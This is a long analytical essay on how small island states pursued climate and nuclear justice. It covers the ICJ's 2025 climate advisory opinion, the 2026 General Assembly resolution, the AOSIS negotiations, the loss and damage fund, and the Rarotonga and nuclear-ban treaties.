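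States that have joined the convention must therefore take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control these emissions. According to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024), the test of which measures are necessary is objective and depends partly on the best available science, so governments cannot simply choose for themselves. The duty is one of due diligence, but the standard is "stringent", and it can be stricter still for pollution that spreads to other states. Governments must assess the environmental impact of planned projects, public or private, that could cause substantial pollution through emissions, and they must help vulnerable developing countries. The tribunal also held, as Just Security noted, that complying with the Paris Agreement is not necessarily enough.

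The island states could now cite the Tribunal's opinion in The Hague. They had also tested their arguments before a friendlier court, with a question confined to one treaty. The drawback is that the United States, which has not joined that treaty, can say that the Tribunal's findings do not apply to it.

### Two weeks in The Hague

The climate case moved slowly, partly because the islands asked for more time. The Court originally set a deadline of 20 October 2023 for written statements. Vanuatu and 14 other states requested an extension, as did the island states' commission and Chile. Kiribati, Nauru and others made further requests, and the Court eventually extended the deadline to 22 March 2024. It also postponed the deadline for comments by nearly seven months, to August. The delay was probably worthwhile, because small legal offices had to write their own statements and then read and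 answer those of much larger countries.

The Court eventually received 91 written statements and 62 sets of comments, according to *How small island nations are shaping global climate law at the ICJ* by Fitzmaurice, who was on the Marshall Islands' legal team. The Court also admitted international organisations, including AOSIS, the island states' commission and OPEC (the oil exporters' group), and let the Cook Islands, which is not a UN member, take part. A week before the hearings, the judges met scientists who had written reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Campaign groups could submit papers, but these did not become part of the case file.

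Ninety-six states spoke at the hearings between 2 and 13 December 2024. Vanuatu went first, and its speakers included one of the student campaigners, Cynthia Houniuhi. The copy of the opinion sent to the UN General Assembly lists everyone who spoke, and shows how much small governments relied on outside lawyers. Barbados brought two from a private firm and Tuvalu brought an Oxford professor, while the United States sent one State Department lawyer.

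The Marshall Islands linked the harm it had suffered from nuclear testing to the harm from climate change. Its ambassador, John Silk, told the judges that rising seas threaten a dome of American nuclear waste, and that people displaced by the tests may have to move again. Its deputy attorney general argued that states had known since at least the 1960s, long before any climate treaty, that emissions would cause significant harm. If the Court agreed, states could be responsible for decades of emissions that predate the treaties. Large emitters argued that the climate treaties alone determined their obligations.

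### What the Court held in July 2025

The Court gave its opinion on 23 July 2025, nearly 28 months after the request and six years after the students began. The opinion was unanimous, so opponents had no casting vote to cite. According to the American Society of International Law, it was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history.

The judges rejected the argument that the climate treaties exclude other law. The duty to prevent significant harm, which arbitrators had applied to one smelter in the Trail case, also applies to greenhouse gases from many sources. It requires due diligence, which means states must use all the means reasonably available to them. The standard is stringent but varies with a country's resources. A state that fully complies with the climate treaties probably meets most of this duty. A state outside them has to show that its policies are equally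 good. This matters for the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

The two courts differ in emphasis on this point. The Tribunal had warned that complying with the Paris Agreement might not be enough, while the ICJ treated compliance with the climate treaties as a sign that a state was largely doing what customary international law requires. A government defending its climate record will prefer the ICJ's position.

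**The 1.5°C limit.** The Paris Agreement calls for keeping warming "well below" 2°C and for efforts to stay within 1.5°C. The Court held that 1.5°C is now the parties' primary agreed goal, although even that much warming is not safe, as IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* notes. Governments write their own national climate plans, but the plans together must be capable of meeting the goal, and governments must make serious efforts to carry them out. A state can miss its target without breaking the law if it has done its best.

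The Court did not treat private companies' emissions as the conduct of the states where they operate, but it said a government's own failure to regulate them can be unlawful. Its examples included fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licences. In the earlier pulp mills case, the Court had already said that due diligence includes "administrative control applicable to public and private operators", as quoted in Völkerrechtsblog's analysis. The climate opinion's reasoning on private companies is the part that would transfer most easily to a question about AI developers.

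To establish causation, an injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between its loss and a wrongful act. The Court kept this ordinary test but said that a climate case could meet it. Scientists must first connect the damage to climate change, and the claimant must then connect it to the conduct of a particular state or group of states. The judges admitted that the link is weaker than for local pollution, and left later courts to decide each case on its facts.

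The Court held that when several states contribute to the same damage, an injured country can pursue each of them separately. This eases the problem of absent states that Britain raised against the Marshall Islands, but does not remove it.

**Reparation.** A state that breaches its climate duties must end the breach, may have to guarantee that it will not repeat it, and must repair the injury if the claimant proves that the breach caused it. Repair can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation or acknowledging the breach, for example by apologising. States owe their climate duties to the world as a whole, so an uninjured country can demand that a breach stop, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

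International lawyers usually expect a state to have territory, people and a government. Rising seas could leave Tuvalu and Kiribati without territory. The Court held that once a state exists, losing one of these elements "would not necessarily" end its statehood. It also held that countries need not redraw their maritime boundaries as coastlines retreat, which protects the islands' fishing grounds and the licence fees they earn from them.

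The Court left open some of the questions with the most money at stake. It did not name any state that had broken the law, calculate what any state owed or set national emissions limits. It also declined to say when the duties began, which it considered outside the question, so the Marshall Islands' argument about the 1960s remains unanswered. The Court's statement that a state would "not necessarily" lose its statehood if it lost its territory offers little reassurance to a country that may lose all its land. The opinion created no new right to sue, so Tuvalu would still need the consent of any state it took to the Court.

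### The vote of May 2026

Vanuatu returned to the Assembly to ask members to endorse the opinion and act on it. It led a core group of 13 states. Only Vanuatu, Micronesia, Sierra Leone and Singapore had also belonged to the 2023 group. The newcomers included the Netherlands and Palau, which had made its own proposal 15 years earlier.

Vanuatu found it harder to win support for the Court's opinion than for the request. Shetye, Campos and Schnakenberg, who work for the campaign group World's Youth for Climate Justice, count eleven rounds of consultations. An early draft proposed an international register in which countries could record climate damage. Vanuatu's group dropped the register to win more votes, according to Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change*. Even so, only 63 other states co-sponsored Vanuatu's text (Kouchakji, 2026, *Climate crisis*), fewer than half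 as many as had sponsored the request.

Opponents then offered four amendments. Saudi Arabia wanted states to comply with their duties "taking into account the views of the Court, as appropriate" instead of "as identified by the Court". Kuwait wanted to delete the provision for a future debate on the subject. The other two concerned climate finance and the wording on fossil fuels. Vanuatu's motion that the Assembly vote on all four together passed by 92 votes to 56. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait withdrew their amendments to avoid a joint vote, and later reintroduced them for separate votes.

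| Proposed change | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and fossil fuel wording (one vote) | 53 | 91 |
| Delete the future debate | 33 | 100 |
| Weaken the reference to the Court | 34 | 97 |

Shetye and colleagues say that this manoeuvring "backfired". The finance amendment deserves more sympathy than the others. Algeria, which introduced it, argued that rich countries should not demand action from poorer ones without mentioning the money they had promised, and Egypt, Pakistan and India made similar arguments. Palau, speaking for AOSIS, replied that the Assembly was the wrong place to renegotiate the Paris Agreement. Vanuatu kept its text intact by joining the finance proposal to the one on fossil fuels, but this also denied developing countries a separate vote on finance, which mattered to many of them.

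The Assembly adopted the resolution on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against, and the Trump administration had lobbied other governments beforehand. China voted in favour, according to the UN General Assembly record. India abstained, as did Türkiye and Ethiopia, the hosts of the next two UN climate conferences. Kiribati and Dominica had co-sponsored the text but did not vote, so not voting is poor evidence of opposition.

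In the resolution, which 141 governments voted for, the UN General Assembly called on all states to comply with the duties the Court had identified. It urged them to pursue the 1.5°C goal by tripling renewable energy capacity, doubling the rate of efficiency improvements by 2030 and moving away from fossil fuels. It went further than the judges on statehood by affirming "the continuity of statehood in the face of sea level rise", which Tuvalu can quote to any government that voted for the resolution.

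The resolution requires little in practice. During the session that opens in September 2027, the Secretary-General must report on ways to advance compliance, and the Assembly will return to the subject in the next session. But the report must not imply "any determination of responsibility", and it gets no new money. Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026) called the resolution flawed for this reason. Vanuatu's group had probably conceded as much as it could without making the resolution pointless.

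The American delegate objected that the resolution treated a non-binding opinion as "irrefutably authoritative". She was right that it is not binding, but the treaties and customary rules it interprets do bind states, and a government that rejects the Court's interpretation needs a better one. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* argues that the vote signals governments' acceptance of the Court's conclusions as an accurate statement of the law. This is a reasonable view of the states that voted yes, though some may have voted more to support Vanuatu than because they agreed with every paragraph of the opinion.

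The climate request took longer than the other two mainly because of the written stage.

| Stage | Nuclear weapons | Law of the sea | Climate, ICJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of campaign to request | About 2½ years | 13 months | About 4 years |
| Request to first hearing | 10 months | 9 months | 20 months |
| First hearing to opinion | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Opinion to Assembly resolution on it | 5 months | None | 10 months |

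### The opinion in other courts

Courts cited the opinion before the Assembly acted on it. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights referred to it in a case about Norwegian oil exploration. The judges held that before approving production, governments should assess the emissions from burning the oil, but found that Norway had not violated the applicants' rights. In January 2026 a district court in The Hague also cited the opinion in ruling that the Netherlands had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The court ordered the government to set binding emissions targets and plan for the island's protection.

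The Bonaire ruling shows why national courts may matter more to the people affected than a second ICJ opinion. A Dutch court can order the Dutch government to act. But it did so mainly under European human rights law, and used the ICJ opinion only to support its reasoning. Bonaire's people were also suing the government they live under, while someone in Tuvalu has no comparable claim in a Texan or Chinese court.

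In *UN General Assembly endorses ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, Rive (2026) expects the Assembly's endorsement to strengthen such arguments further. Lawyers whom Kouchakji interviewed are watching a climate case before India's Supreme Court, where claimants could cite the opinion alongside the constitutional right to life. They also think governments could use the opinion if an oil company demands compensation for a cancelled exploration licence, because the state can now reply that international law required it to act.

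## Getting limits written into treaties

Courts can only interpret rules that governments have already accepted, so creating a new limit, such as a ceiling on warming or a ban on a weapon, usually takes a treaty. On climate change, small states have negotiated with the largest emitters and accepted weaker treaty terms to keep them in. On nuclear weapons, small states have also helped write bans without the states that own the weapons.

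### An alliance and an insurance pool

Island governments formed AOSIS in 1990 at a climate conference in Geneva, just before negotiations began on the UN's first climate treaty. The alliance now has 39 members but no charter or regular budget, and it works largely through the UN mission of whichever country holds the chair. Its first chair was Robert Van Lierop, an American lawyer serving as Vanuatu's ambassador. A small group of lawyers in London helped the alliance draft proposals.

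The climate talks suited such a bloc because they run on consensus. Governments never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance, partly because oil exporters objected to one. No bloc can therefore outvote another, AOSIS included, and an agreement that the most exposed countries reject looks like a failure.

In December 1991 Vanuatu, on the alliance's behalf, proposed an insurance pool to compensate small island and low-lying developing countries for losses from sea-level rise. Industrialised countries would have had to pay into it, each according to the average of its shares of the group's national income and carbon dioxide emissions. A country with 30% of the income and 40% of the emissions would have paid 35% of the cost. Vanuatu took the design from a 1963 convention under which European governments share the cost of nuclear accidents, half by national income and half by reactor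 capacity.

Under the insurance pool, an island could have made a claim without proving whose emissions had raised the water on its shore, a problem that later troubled the islands in court. But the pool would have committed industrialised countries to paying, with no obvious upper limit, for damage that will continue for centuries, and they refused. The 1992 climate convention kept only the word "insurance", in a list of measures that governments should consider. Fiji, Kiribati, Nauru and Tuvalu declared when they signed or joined it that they were not giving up any rights under the law of state responsibility.

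AOSIS also put forward the first draft of a protocol to the convention. Trinidad and Tobago submitted it for the alliance in 1994, proposing that developed countries cut their carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required them to cut greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5% by 2008–2012, and the United States never ratified it.

### The campaign for 1.5°C

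Neither treaty set a limit on warming. The European Union had favoured 2°C since 1996, and by 2009 most large economies were ready to accept that figure. AOSIS wanted 1.5°C because coral reefs and the lowest islands might not survive more warming than that. Fiji's president, Naiqama Lalabalavu, told the UN in 2026 that half a degree was "the difference between adaptation and relocation" (McDermott 2026, *In their words*).

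At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, Tuvalu proposed a new binding protocol with the lower limit. China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed a formal discussion of it, and the session was suspended in deadlock. All three were developing countries, like Tuvalu, and China and India were building coal power stations to bring hundreds of millions of people out of poverty.

A small group of leaders then wrote the Copenhagen Accord with a 2°C limit. Tuvalu's negotiator, Ian Fry, compared the money it offered to "thirty pieces of silver". He and a handful of other delegates stopped the conference from adopting it. Mohamed Nasheed, the president of the Maldives, urged delegates to accept it. The alliance had split over whether a weak agreement was better than none.

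The islands did get a clause in the Accord saying that a review by 2015 should consider the 1.5°C limit. Governments confirmed the review the following year, and experts spent two years taking evidence for it. They reported in 2015 that 2°C was not a safe "guardrail". AOSIS could therefore go to the Paris conference that December with a finding from a process its opponents had approved. A promise to review a limit commits a reluctant government to very little, which is probably why the islands could get one but not the limit itself.

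### The High Ambition Coalition and the price of Paris

Tony de Brum, the Marshallese foreign minister behind the nuclear lawsuits, began holding private meetings in mid-2015 with ministers from rich and poor countries. In the second week of the Paris conference, the group announced itself as the High Ambition Coalition. It included the European Union and, by the EU's count, 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The United States joined within a day or so and Brazil near the end, but China and India stayed out.

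The coalition wanted the agreement to mention 1.5°C, set a long-term goal for emissions, review national plans every five years and track every country's progress under a common system. The United States and the EU had their own reasons to join. Common tracking would also apply to China, and a coalition led by the Marshall Islands made it harder to present the talks as a contest between rich and poor. The coalition never negotiated as a formal bloc, and some critics dismissed it as a publicity exercise. Brazil's decision to join suggests the coalition had some effect, because Brazil usually negotiated alongside China and India.

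The Paris Agreement committed governments to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, which the ICJ later treated as their primary goal. In exchange, the island states accepted that national targets would not be binding. The Obama administration needed this concession because the Senate would not have approved binding targets.

The other concession concerned loss and damage, the harm from climate change that countries cannot avoid by adapting. AOSIS wanted an article on it separate from the one on adaptation. The United States and other rich countries accepted Article 8 on condition that the conference also adopt a decision stating that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

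The islands gave up less than that wording suggests. The sentence is in the decision that accompanied the agreement and applies only to Article 8. The Marshall Islands, Tuvalu and Vanuatu were among the countries that declared when they joined that they kept their rights under other international law, and the ICJ has since held that the climate treaties do not displace that law. But the sentence did rule out the idea behind the insurance pool, since any money the islands obtained under Article 8 would be a gift.

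### The loss and damage fund

Governments took seven more years to agree on a fund. At the climate conference in Egypt in 2022, the developing countries stayed united behind the demand, and the EU dropped its opposition in the last days. Contributions are voluntary, and the rules that governments approved a year later in Dubai again specify that payments involve no liability or compensation.

By late 2025 governments had pledged a little under $800 million to the loss and damage fund and paid in roughly half of it. Hurricane Dorian alone did $3.4 billion of damage in the Bahamas in 2019, according to McDermott, more than four times the total pledged for all developing countries. The fund's board set aside $250 million for a first round of grants of $5 million to $20 million each, enough for 12 to 50 projects. At least half of the money must go to small island states and the least developed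 countries. The United States, which had pledged $17.5 million, left the board in March 2025.

Four years after the decision in Egypt, the loss and damage fund had few pledges, demand far exceeded the money available, and countries hit by disasters were still waiting for support, according to SEJ's *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026). Island leaders made the same complaint during much of the General Assembly's debate that September. Global Issues' *The Takeaway* (2026) quotes Saint Lucia's prime minister, Philip J. Pierre, as saying, "Climate finance is not charity." Under the rules that governments accepted in Paris and Dubai, however, contributions to the fund are legally very close to charity. A compulsory levy would have produced a predictable income, but the fund's board has to ask for money repeatedly.

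### The declaration on sea-level rise

On 24 September 2026 the General Assembly approved its first declaration on sea-level rise. McDermott reported that the declaration aims to replace fragmented initiatives with sustained, coordinated and adequately funded action. The islands had worked towards it since at least September 2024, when the Assembly held its first high-level meeting on the subject.

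The declaration is not binding, but it may help the islands in later negotiations. The 1992 convention treats sea-level rise as one of many effects of warming and does not address some questions the islands face, such as who may fish in the waters around an island that has disappeared. Tuvalu has about 26 square kilometres of land and claims some 750,000 square kilometres of ocean, according to Global Issues, so nearly everything it could lose under the law of the sea lies offshore. It can now cite the declaration, which is devoted to sea-level rise, and the passage on continued statehood in the climate resolution of May 2026. The call for adequate funding is weaker because the Assembly cannot make any member pay.

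### The South Pacific nuclear-free zone

Pacific governments had tried a different approach to nuclear testing, a treaty to make the South Pacific a nuclear-free zone. Leaders meeting on Rarotonga in the Cook Islands opened it for signature on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and it came into force the following year. Its members may not make, acquire or test nuclear weapons, let anyone station them on their territory, or dump radioactive waste at sea in the zone.

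Allies can represent the interests of powerful states that are left out of negotiations. The nuclear-armed states did not help negotiate the treaty, but Australia, a US ally, did. It wanted a treaty the United States could accept, so each member may decide for itself whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft that might be carrying nuclear weapons. Vanuatu thought this too weak and stayed out for a decade.

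The drafters added three protocols for outside powers to sign. Under Protocol 1, Britain, France and the United States would apply the treaty's bans to their territories in the zone. Under Protocol 2, all five recognised nuclear-weapon states would agree not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members, and under Protocol 3 they would agree not to test in the zone. The Soviet Union and China, which had no territories or test sites there, had ratified Protocols 2 and 3 by the end of 1988, while France kept testing at Moruroa.

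The other three powers signed on 25 March 1996, two months after France's last test. France and Britain ratified soon afterwards, but the United States never has. The zone did not stop the French tests, which ended after worldwide protests and once French scientists had the data they wanted. But because a legal text already existed when France was ready to stop, its decision became a treaty obligation that a later president could not quietly reverse. Regional groups have since taken a similar first step on autonomous weapons by issuing declarations.

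### From humanitarian conferences to a ban

Between March 2013 and December 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people. The hosts steered discussion toward burns, fallout and famine, on which doctors and test survivors could speak with more authority, and away from deterrence, where the nuclear-armed states were the acknowledged experts. Attendance rose from 127 governments in Oslo to 158 in Vienna. Austria then drew up a pledge to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and 127 governments endorsed it.

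The choice of forum mattered as much as the subject. The usual forum for disarmament treaties, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, works by consensus, so any nuclear-armed member can block negotiations. Supporters of a ban went instead to the General Assembly, which voted by 113 to 35 in December 2016 to open talks that no state could block. On 7 July 2017, negotiators in New York adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against, and Singapore abstained. Norway, which had hosted the first conference, stayed away. Brown (2026), in *An Analysis of the TPNW's Implementation and Potential for Impact*, attributes Norway's position to its reliance on NATO's nuclear protection.

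The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from helping anyone else to do so. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, after 50 ratifications, ten of them from Pacific countries. By the end of 2026 it had 75 members and another 26 signatories, according to Islands Business' *Nuclear ban treaty review opens amid rising global threats* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and the United States, Britain and France said on the day it was adopted that they did not intend ever to do so.

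Under Article 4 of the ban, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), a nuclear-armed state that joins before disarming must submit, within 60 days, a time-bound plan for the verified and irreversible elimination of its weapons programme. The Rarotonga protocols required much less of the nuclear powers, which could sign and keep all their warheads. The ban's drafters chose a clear rule over one that would have been easier to accept, and any lesser commitment would have weakened their claim that nuclear weapons are illegitimate in anyone's hands.

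### Help for victims, and who owes it

Articles 6 and 7 deal with harm that has already happened. Under Article 6, each member must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people in its jurisdiction whom nuclear weapons have harmed, help them take part in social and economic life, and take steps towards cleaning up contaminated land. Article 7 gives members a right to seek help and requires other members to provide it if they can. It also makes any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for assisting affected members. This last duty currently applies to no member, because no state that has used or tested nuclear weapons has joined.

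Kiribati and Kazakhstan have led the work on both articles, and they co-chair the members' working group on them. Kazakhstan inherited the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, where Moscow carried out 456 tests, and has the diplomats and laboratories that Kiribati lacks. In 2023 the two countries took a resolution on help for affected countries to the General Assembly, where it passed in committee by 171 votes to four, with Britain, France, Russia and North Korea against. Many US allies that reject the ban voted for the resolution, which suggests that help for victims can win support well beyond the treaty's members.

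The partners' main project has been an international trust fund. Members agreed in 2022 to study the idea, and in March 2025 they approved a Kazakh and Kiribati proposal with the aim of launching the fund at the 2026 review conference, according to The Astana Times' *UN Nuclear Weapons Ban Conference Chaired by Kazakhstan Concludes with Key Agreements*. In *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund*, Atwood and Delaflora Cassol (2026) set out three options: the UN's disarmament office could run the fund, the treaty's members could run it themselves, or members could first collect better data on needs and likely donors. Atwood and Delaflora Cassol also warned that money was increasingly scarce. The Arms Trade Treaty's voluntary fund, one of their models, limits grants to $100,000 for one year. Grants of that size could pay for community health studies, which the Federation of American Scientists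 expected the nuclear fund to support first, but not for cleaning up an atoll.

The first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, postponed the trust fund. Members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus and agreed on a mechanism to help victims, but left its long-term financing unresolved, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The mechanism is voluntary (nuclear-news, *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*, 2026). Perera (2026) reports in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* that members also created a committee to continue work on the fund and a database to match requests for help with offers. This outcome is close to the most cautious of Atwood and Delaflora Cassol's options.

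The declaration attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (quoted in Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). Members could agree on it easily because the governments that believe in deterrence did not attend. All nine nuclear-armed states were absent, as were the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). Germany, Norway and Australia had sent observers to the first two meetings of members, so the treaty now has less contact with American allies than it did then, although its membership has grown.

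The islands' experience with loss and damage suggests that the nuclear ban's fund would have had no money, and if so, postponing it was sensible. But the climate fund does have some rich contributors, because they belong to the treaty behind it. The nuclear ban's members include a few prosperous donors, such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, but none of the countries that caused the nuclear damage.

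### Why the Marshall Islands has not joined

In 2017 the Marshall Islands voted for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but it has not joined. Its absence is awkward for the treaty's supporters, who often cite the Marshallese as victims of nuclear testing. The government has kept working alongside these supporters. The campaign group ICAN won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty, and its *At the UN* (2026) grouped the Marshall Islands' appeal for justice with those of Kazakhstan and Kiribati.

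Marshallese officials have objected mainly to Article 6, which makes an affected country responsible for its own victims and contaminated land. The United States exploded the bombs, but if the Marshall Islands joined, its government would take on a legal duty to treat the survivors and clean up the atolls, while the United States would take on none. Brown is similarly concerned that it remains unclear who must redress nuclear harm and whether those who caused it could avoid full reparation.

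The treaty's defenders can answer, with good legal grounds, that Article 6 expressly leaves other states' duties intact and that Article 7 lets affected members ask for help. Kiribati, also a test site, has gained influence by joining. But the Marshall Islands has more to lose because it is still asking Washington to reopen the 1986 settlement, and American officials could respond by quoting a new treaty that assigns the work to the Marshallese government.

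The Compact of Free Association is probably the other reason. Under it, the Marshall Islands must refrain from acts that Washington decides are incompatible with US defence responsibilities, and in 2023 the United States agreed to provide $2.3 billion over 20 years. Palau also has a Compact, but it ratified the ban in 2018. The difference is probably Kwajalein Atoll, where the US military has a large base and targets test flights of unarmed nuclear missiles. Members of the ban may not assist anyone in developing or possessing nuclear weapons, and hosting those tests could well count as assistance.

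The Marshall Islands' decision to sign the Rarotonga treaty in March 2025 fits both explanations, because the treaty does not require its members to care for victims and bans nuclear explosions but not missile flights.

### When to bargain and when to ban

Island states cannot be safe from rising seas unless the large emitters cut their emissions, so they have little choice but to bargain. Bargaining worked badly in 2009, when the main powers were ready to settle among themselves, and best in 2015, when the American government wanted an agreement and the islands could withhold their approval.

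A bargain can also fail after the treaty is signed. The islands accepted the sentence on liability largely to bring the United States into the Paris Agreement. The United States has since left the agreement, and the Trump administration has announced that the country will leave the 1992 convention too. The sentence remains, and every other rich country can still rely on it. A small state that trades away a claim would do better to make the concession conditional on the other side staying in the treaty, though a great power might well refuse.

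A ban makes more sense when the powerful states will not bargain at all. Reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bring the recognised nuclear powers together with the other members, have now ended without agreement three times in a row, according to Islands Business, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. NATO argued in 2017 that the nuclear weapons ban was "at odds with" existing non-proliferation arrangements, but it is hard to blame the ban for their failures. The 2015 review broke down over a proposed nuclear-free zone in the Middle East, two years before the ban existed, and Russia blocked the 2022 text over references to a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied.

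The nuclear ban has the opposite weakness, since its members were not building nuclear weapons anyway. Its supporters expect it to work through stigma, as the 1997 landmine ban did in reducing the use and trade of mines among states that never joined. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine ban because they feared a Russian attack. Stigma seems to hold best while governments think they can do without the weapon, and the nuclear-armed states have never thought that about nuclear weapons.

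Small states can combine the two approaches, as they did at Rarotonga, by adopting the rule they want among themselves and attaching a protocol that asks less of outsiders. The protocol should state exactly which activity an outside power must stop, because a government under pressure at home may want something to sign at short notice. The drafters must also expect to wait, since France had already finished testing when it signed, almost 11 years after the Rarotonga treaty opened.

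## What the campaigns changed and what they cost

The Rarotonga treaty did little to end French nuclear testing, but it helped make the end permanent. Whether that counts as success depends on the campaign's goal. Small states have tried to change four things: how much attention other governments give a harm, the laws that apply to it, how much money reaches the people harmed, and what powerful states do.

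### Four measures of success

Attention is the easiest of these to win and to exaggerate. Votes and co-sponsorships are better evidence of it than speeches or prizes. A legal rule matters more if judges can apply it or the states it targets have accepted it.

By 13 May 2026 governments had pledged $822 million to the loss and damage fund, but they had signed agreements for only $592 million and paid in $456 million, according to Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action* (2026). CVF-V20, a group of climate-vulnerable countries, put developing countries' needs at $395 billion for 2025 alone in *$250 Million Approved for Initial Phase of Loss and Damage Fund*.

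Conduct is the hardest to judge, because a powerful state may do what campaigners want for its own reasons. The standard estimates of nuclear arsenals come from *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). On climate, Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports the UN Environment Programme's latest count of emissions, and *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) separates human-caused warming from natural swings.

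| | Nuclear weapons | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Two Human Rights Council resolutions on the Marshall Islands, both adopted without a vote | 132 co-sponsors for the 2023 request and 141 votes for the 2026 resolution |
| Legal rules | A ban with 75 members, none of them nuclear-armed | The 1.5°C goal and a unanimous ICJ opinion |
| Money | A $150 million settlement fund, against more than $2.3 billion in assessed claims | $456 million paid into the loss and damage fund, against an estimated need of $395 billion in one year |
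| Conduct | 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were usable, about 130 more than a year earlier | Emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025; human-caused warming of 1.37°C, rising by 0.27°C a decade |

In both campaigns, the results get weaker as powerful states have to give up more. Even if the true need is only a tenth of the $395 billion estimate, the loss and damage fund has received little more than 1% of one year's need. Climate Funds Update (2026) counted only about $144 million in new pledges over two years and called the fund's financial future "tenuous at best".

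The UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026 did not improve that outlook. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that New Zealand thought it premature to give the loss and damage fund more guidance before the fund had approved its first funding requests. By the end, the text no longer mentioned the importance of adequate and predictable resources. The fund's chief executive, Ibrahim Cheikh Diong, said it had to move "from being ridiculous to being relevant" (quoted in PINA, *Global Loss and Damage Fund Chief assures Pacific of real financial action*, 2026).

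### Arsenals and emissions

There is no sign that the nuclear ban or the Marshall Islands' lawsuits have reduced the number of nuclear warheads. The world had about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and most of the reduction since then came from American and Russian agreements and their dismantling of retired weapons. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again, because dismantling is slowing while deployment of new weapons accelerates. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, and in March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal and said the government would stop disclosing its size.

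Pacific campaigns against nuclear testing have a better record. France stopped atmospheric tests after Australia, New Zealand and Fiji went to court and much of the region protested. But by then French engineers were ready to test underground, and Australia and New Zealand had far more influence in Paris than Fiji did.

Climate policy has changed more. When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to Dawn. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme now projects 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026 because of solar and wind power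 and the conflict in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies, according to Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Cheap solar panels and batteries, most of them Chinese, explain much more of this than the islands' efforts do.

The islands' best claim to a share of the credit rests on the 1.5°C goal. The Paris conference asked the UN's climate science panel for a report on that limit. In 2018 the panel reported that meeting it would require carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050, about two decades earlier than for 2°C. Within a few years most large economies had adopted net-zero targets, many of them for 2050. Without the islands there would probably have been no such report, and governments might have chosen later dates. But the targets are still mostly promises. Current pledges would cut emissions by 5–8% between 2025 and 2030, while Carbon Brief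 says an 18% cut is needed to keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible.

The UN Environment Programme calls that overshoot "imminent and unavoidable". At the present rate, human-caused warming will pass 1.5°C around 2030. According to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026), 2026 is virtually certain to be the second calendar year above that level. However, a strong El Niño has added to the heat, and the Paris goal refers to a long-term average. The islands' greatest diplomatic success is therefore a limit the world is about to exceed, though it still has some use because governments can argue about how to get back below it.

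### Whose influence it was

Researchers have studied the islands' influence mainly by reconstructing negotiations. *'Borrowing' Power to Influence International Negotiations* (Carola Betzold, 2010) follows AOSIS from 1990 to 1997 and argues that it made up for its weakness by drawing on outside sources of power, such as shared principles and stronger allies. *Small Island Developing States and International Climate Change Negotiations* (Inès de Águeda Corneloup and Arthur Mol, 2014) looks at the Copenhagen period and stresses moral leadership.

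Researchers writing case studies of this kind often use process tracing, following a proposal through drafts, meeting records and interviews to find out when and why opponents gave way. This can show how influence worked in one negotiation, but not how often small states succeed. Delegates also tend to remember their own part too favorably.

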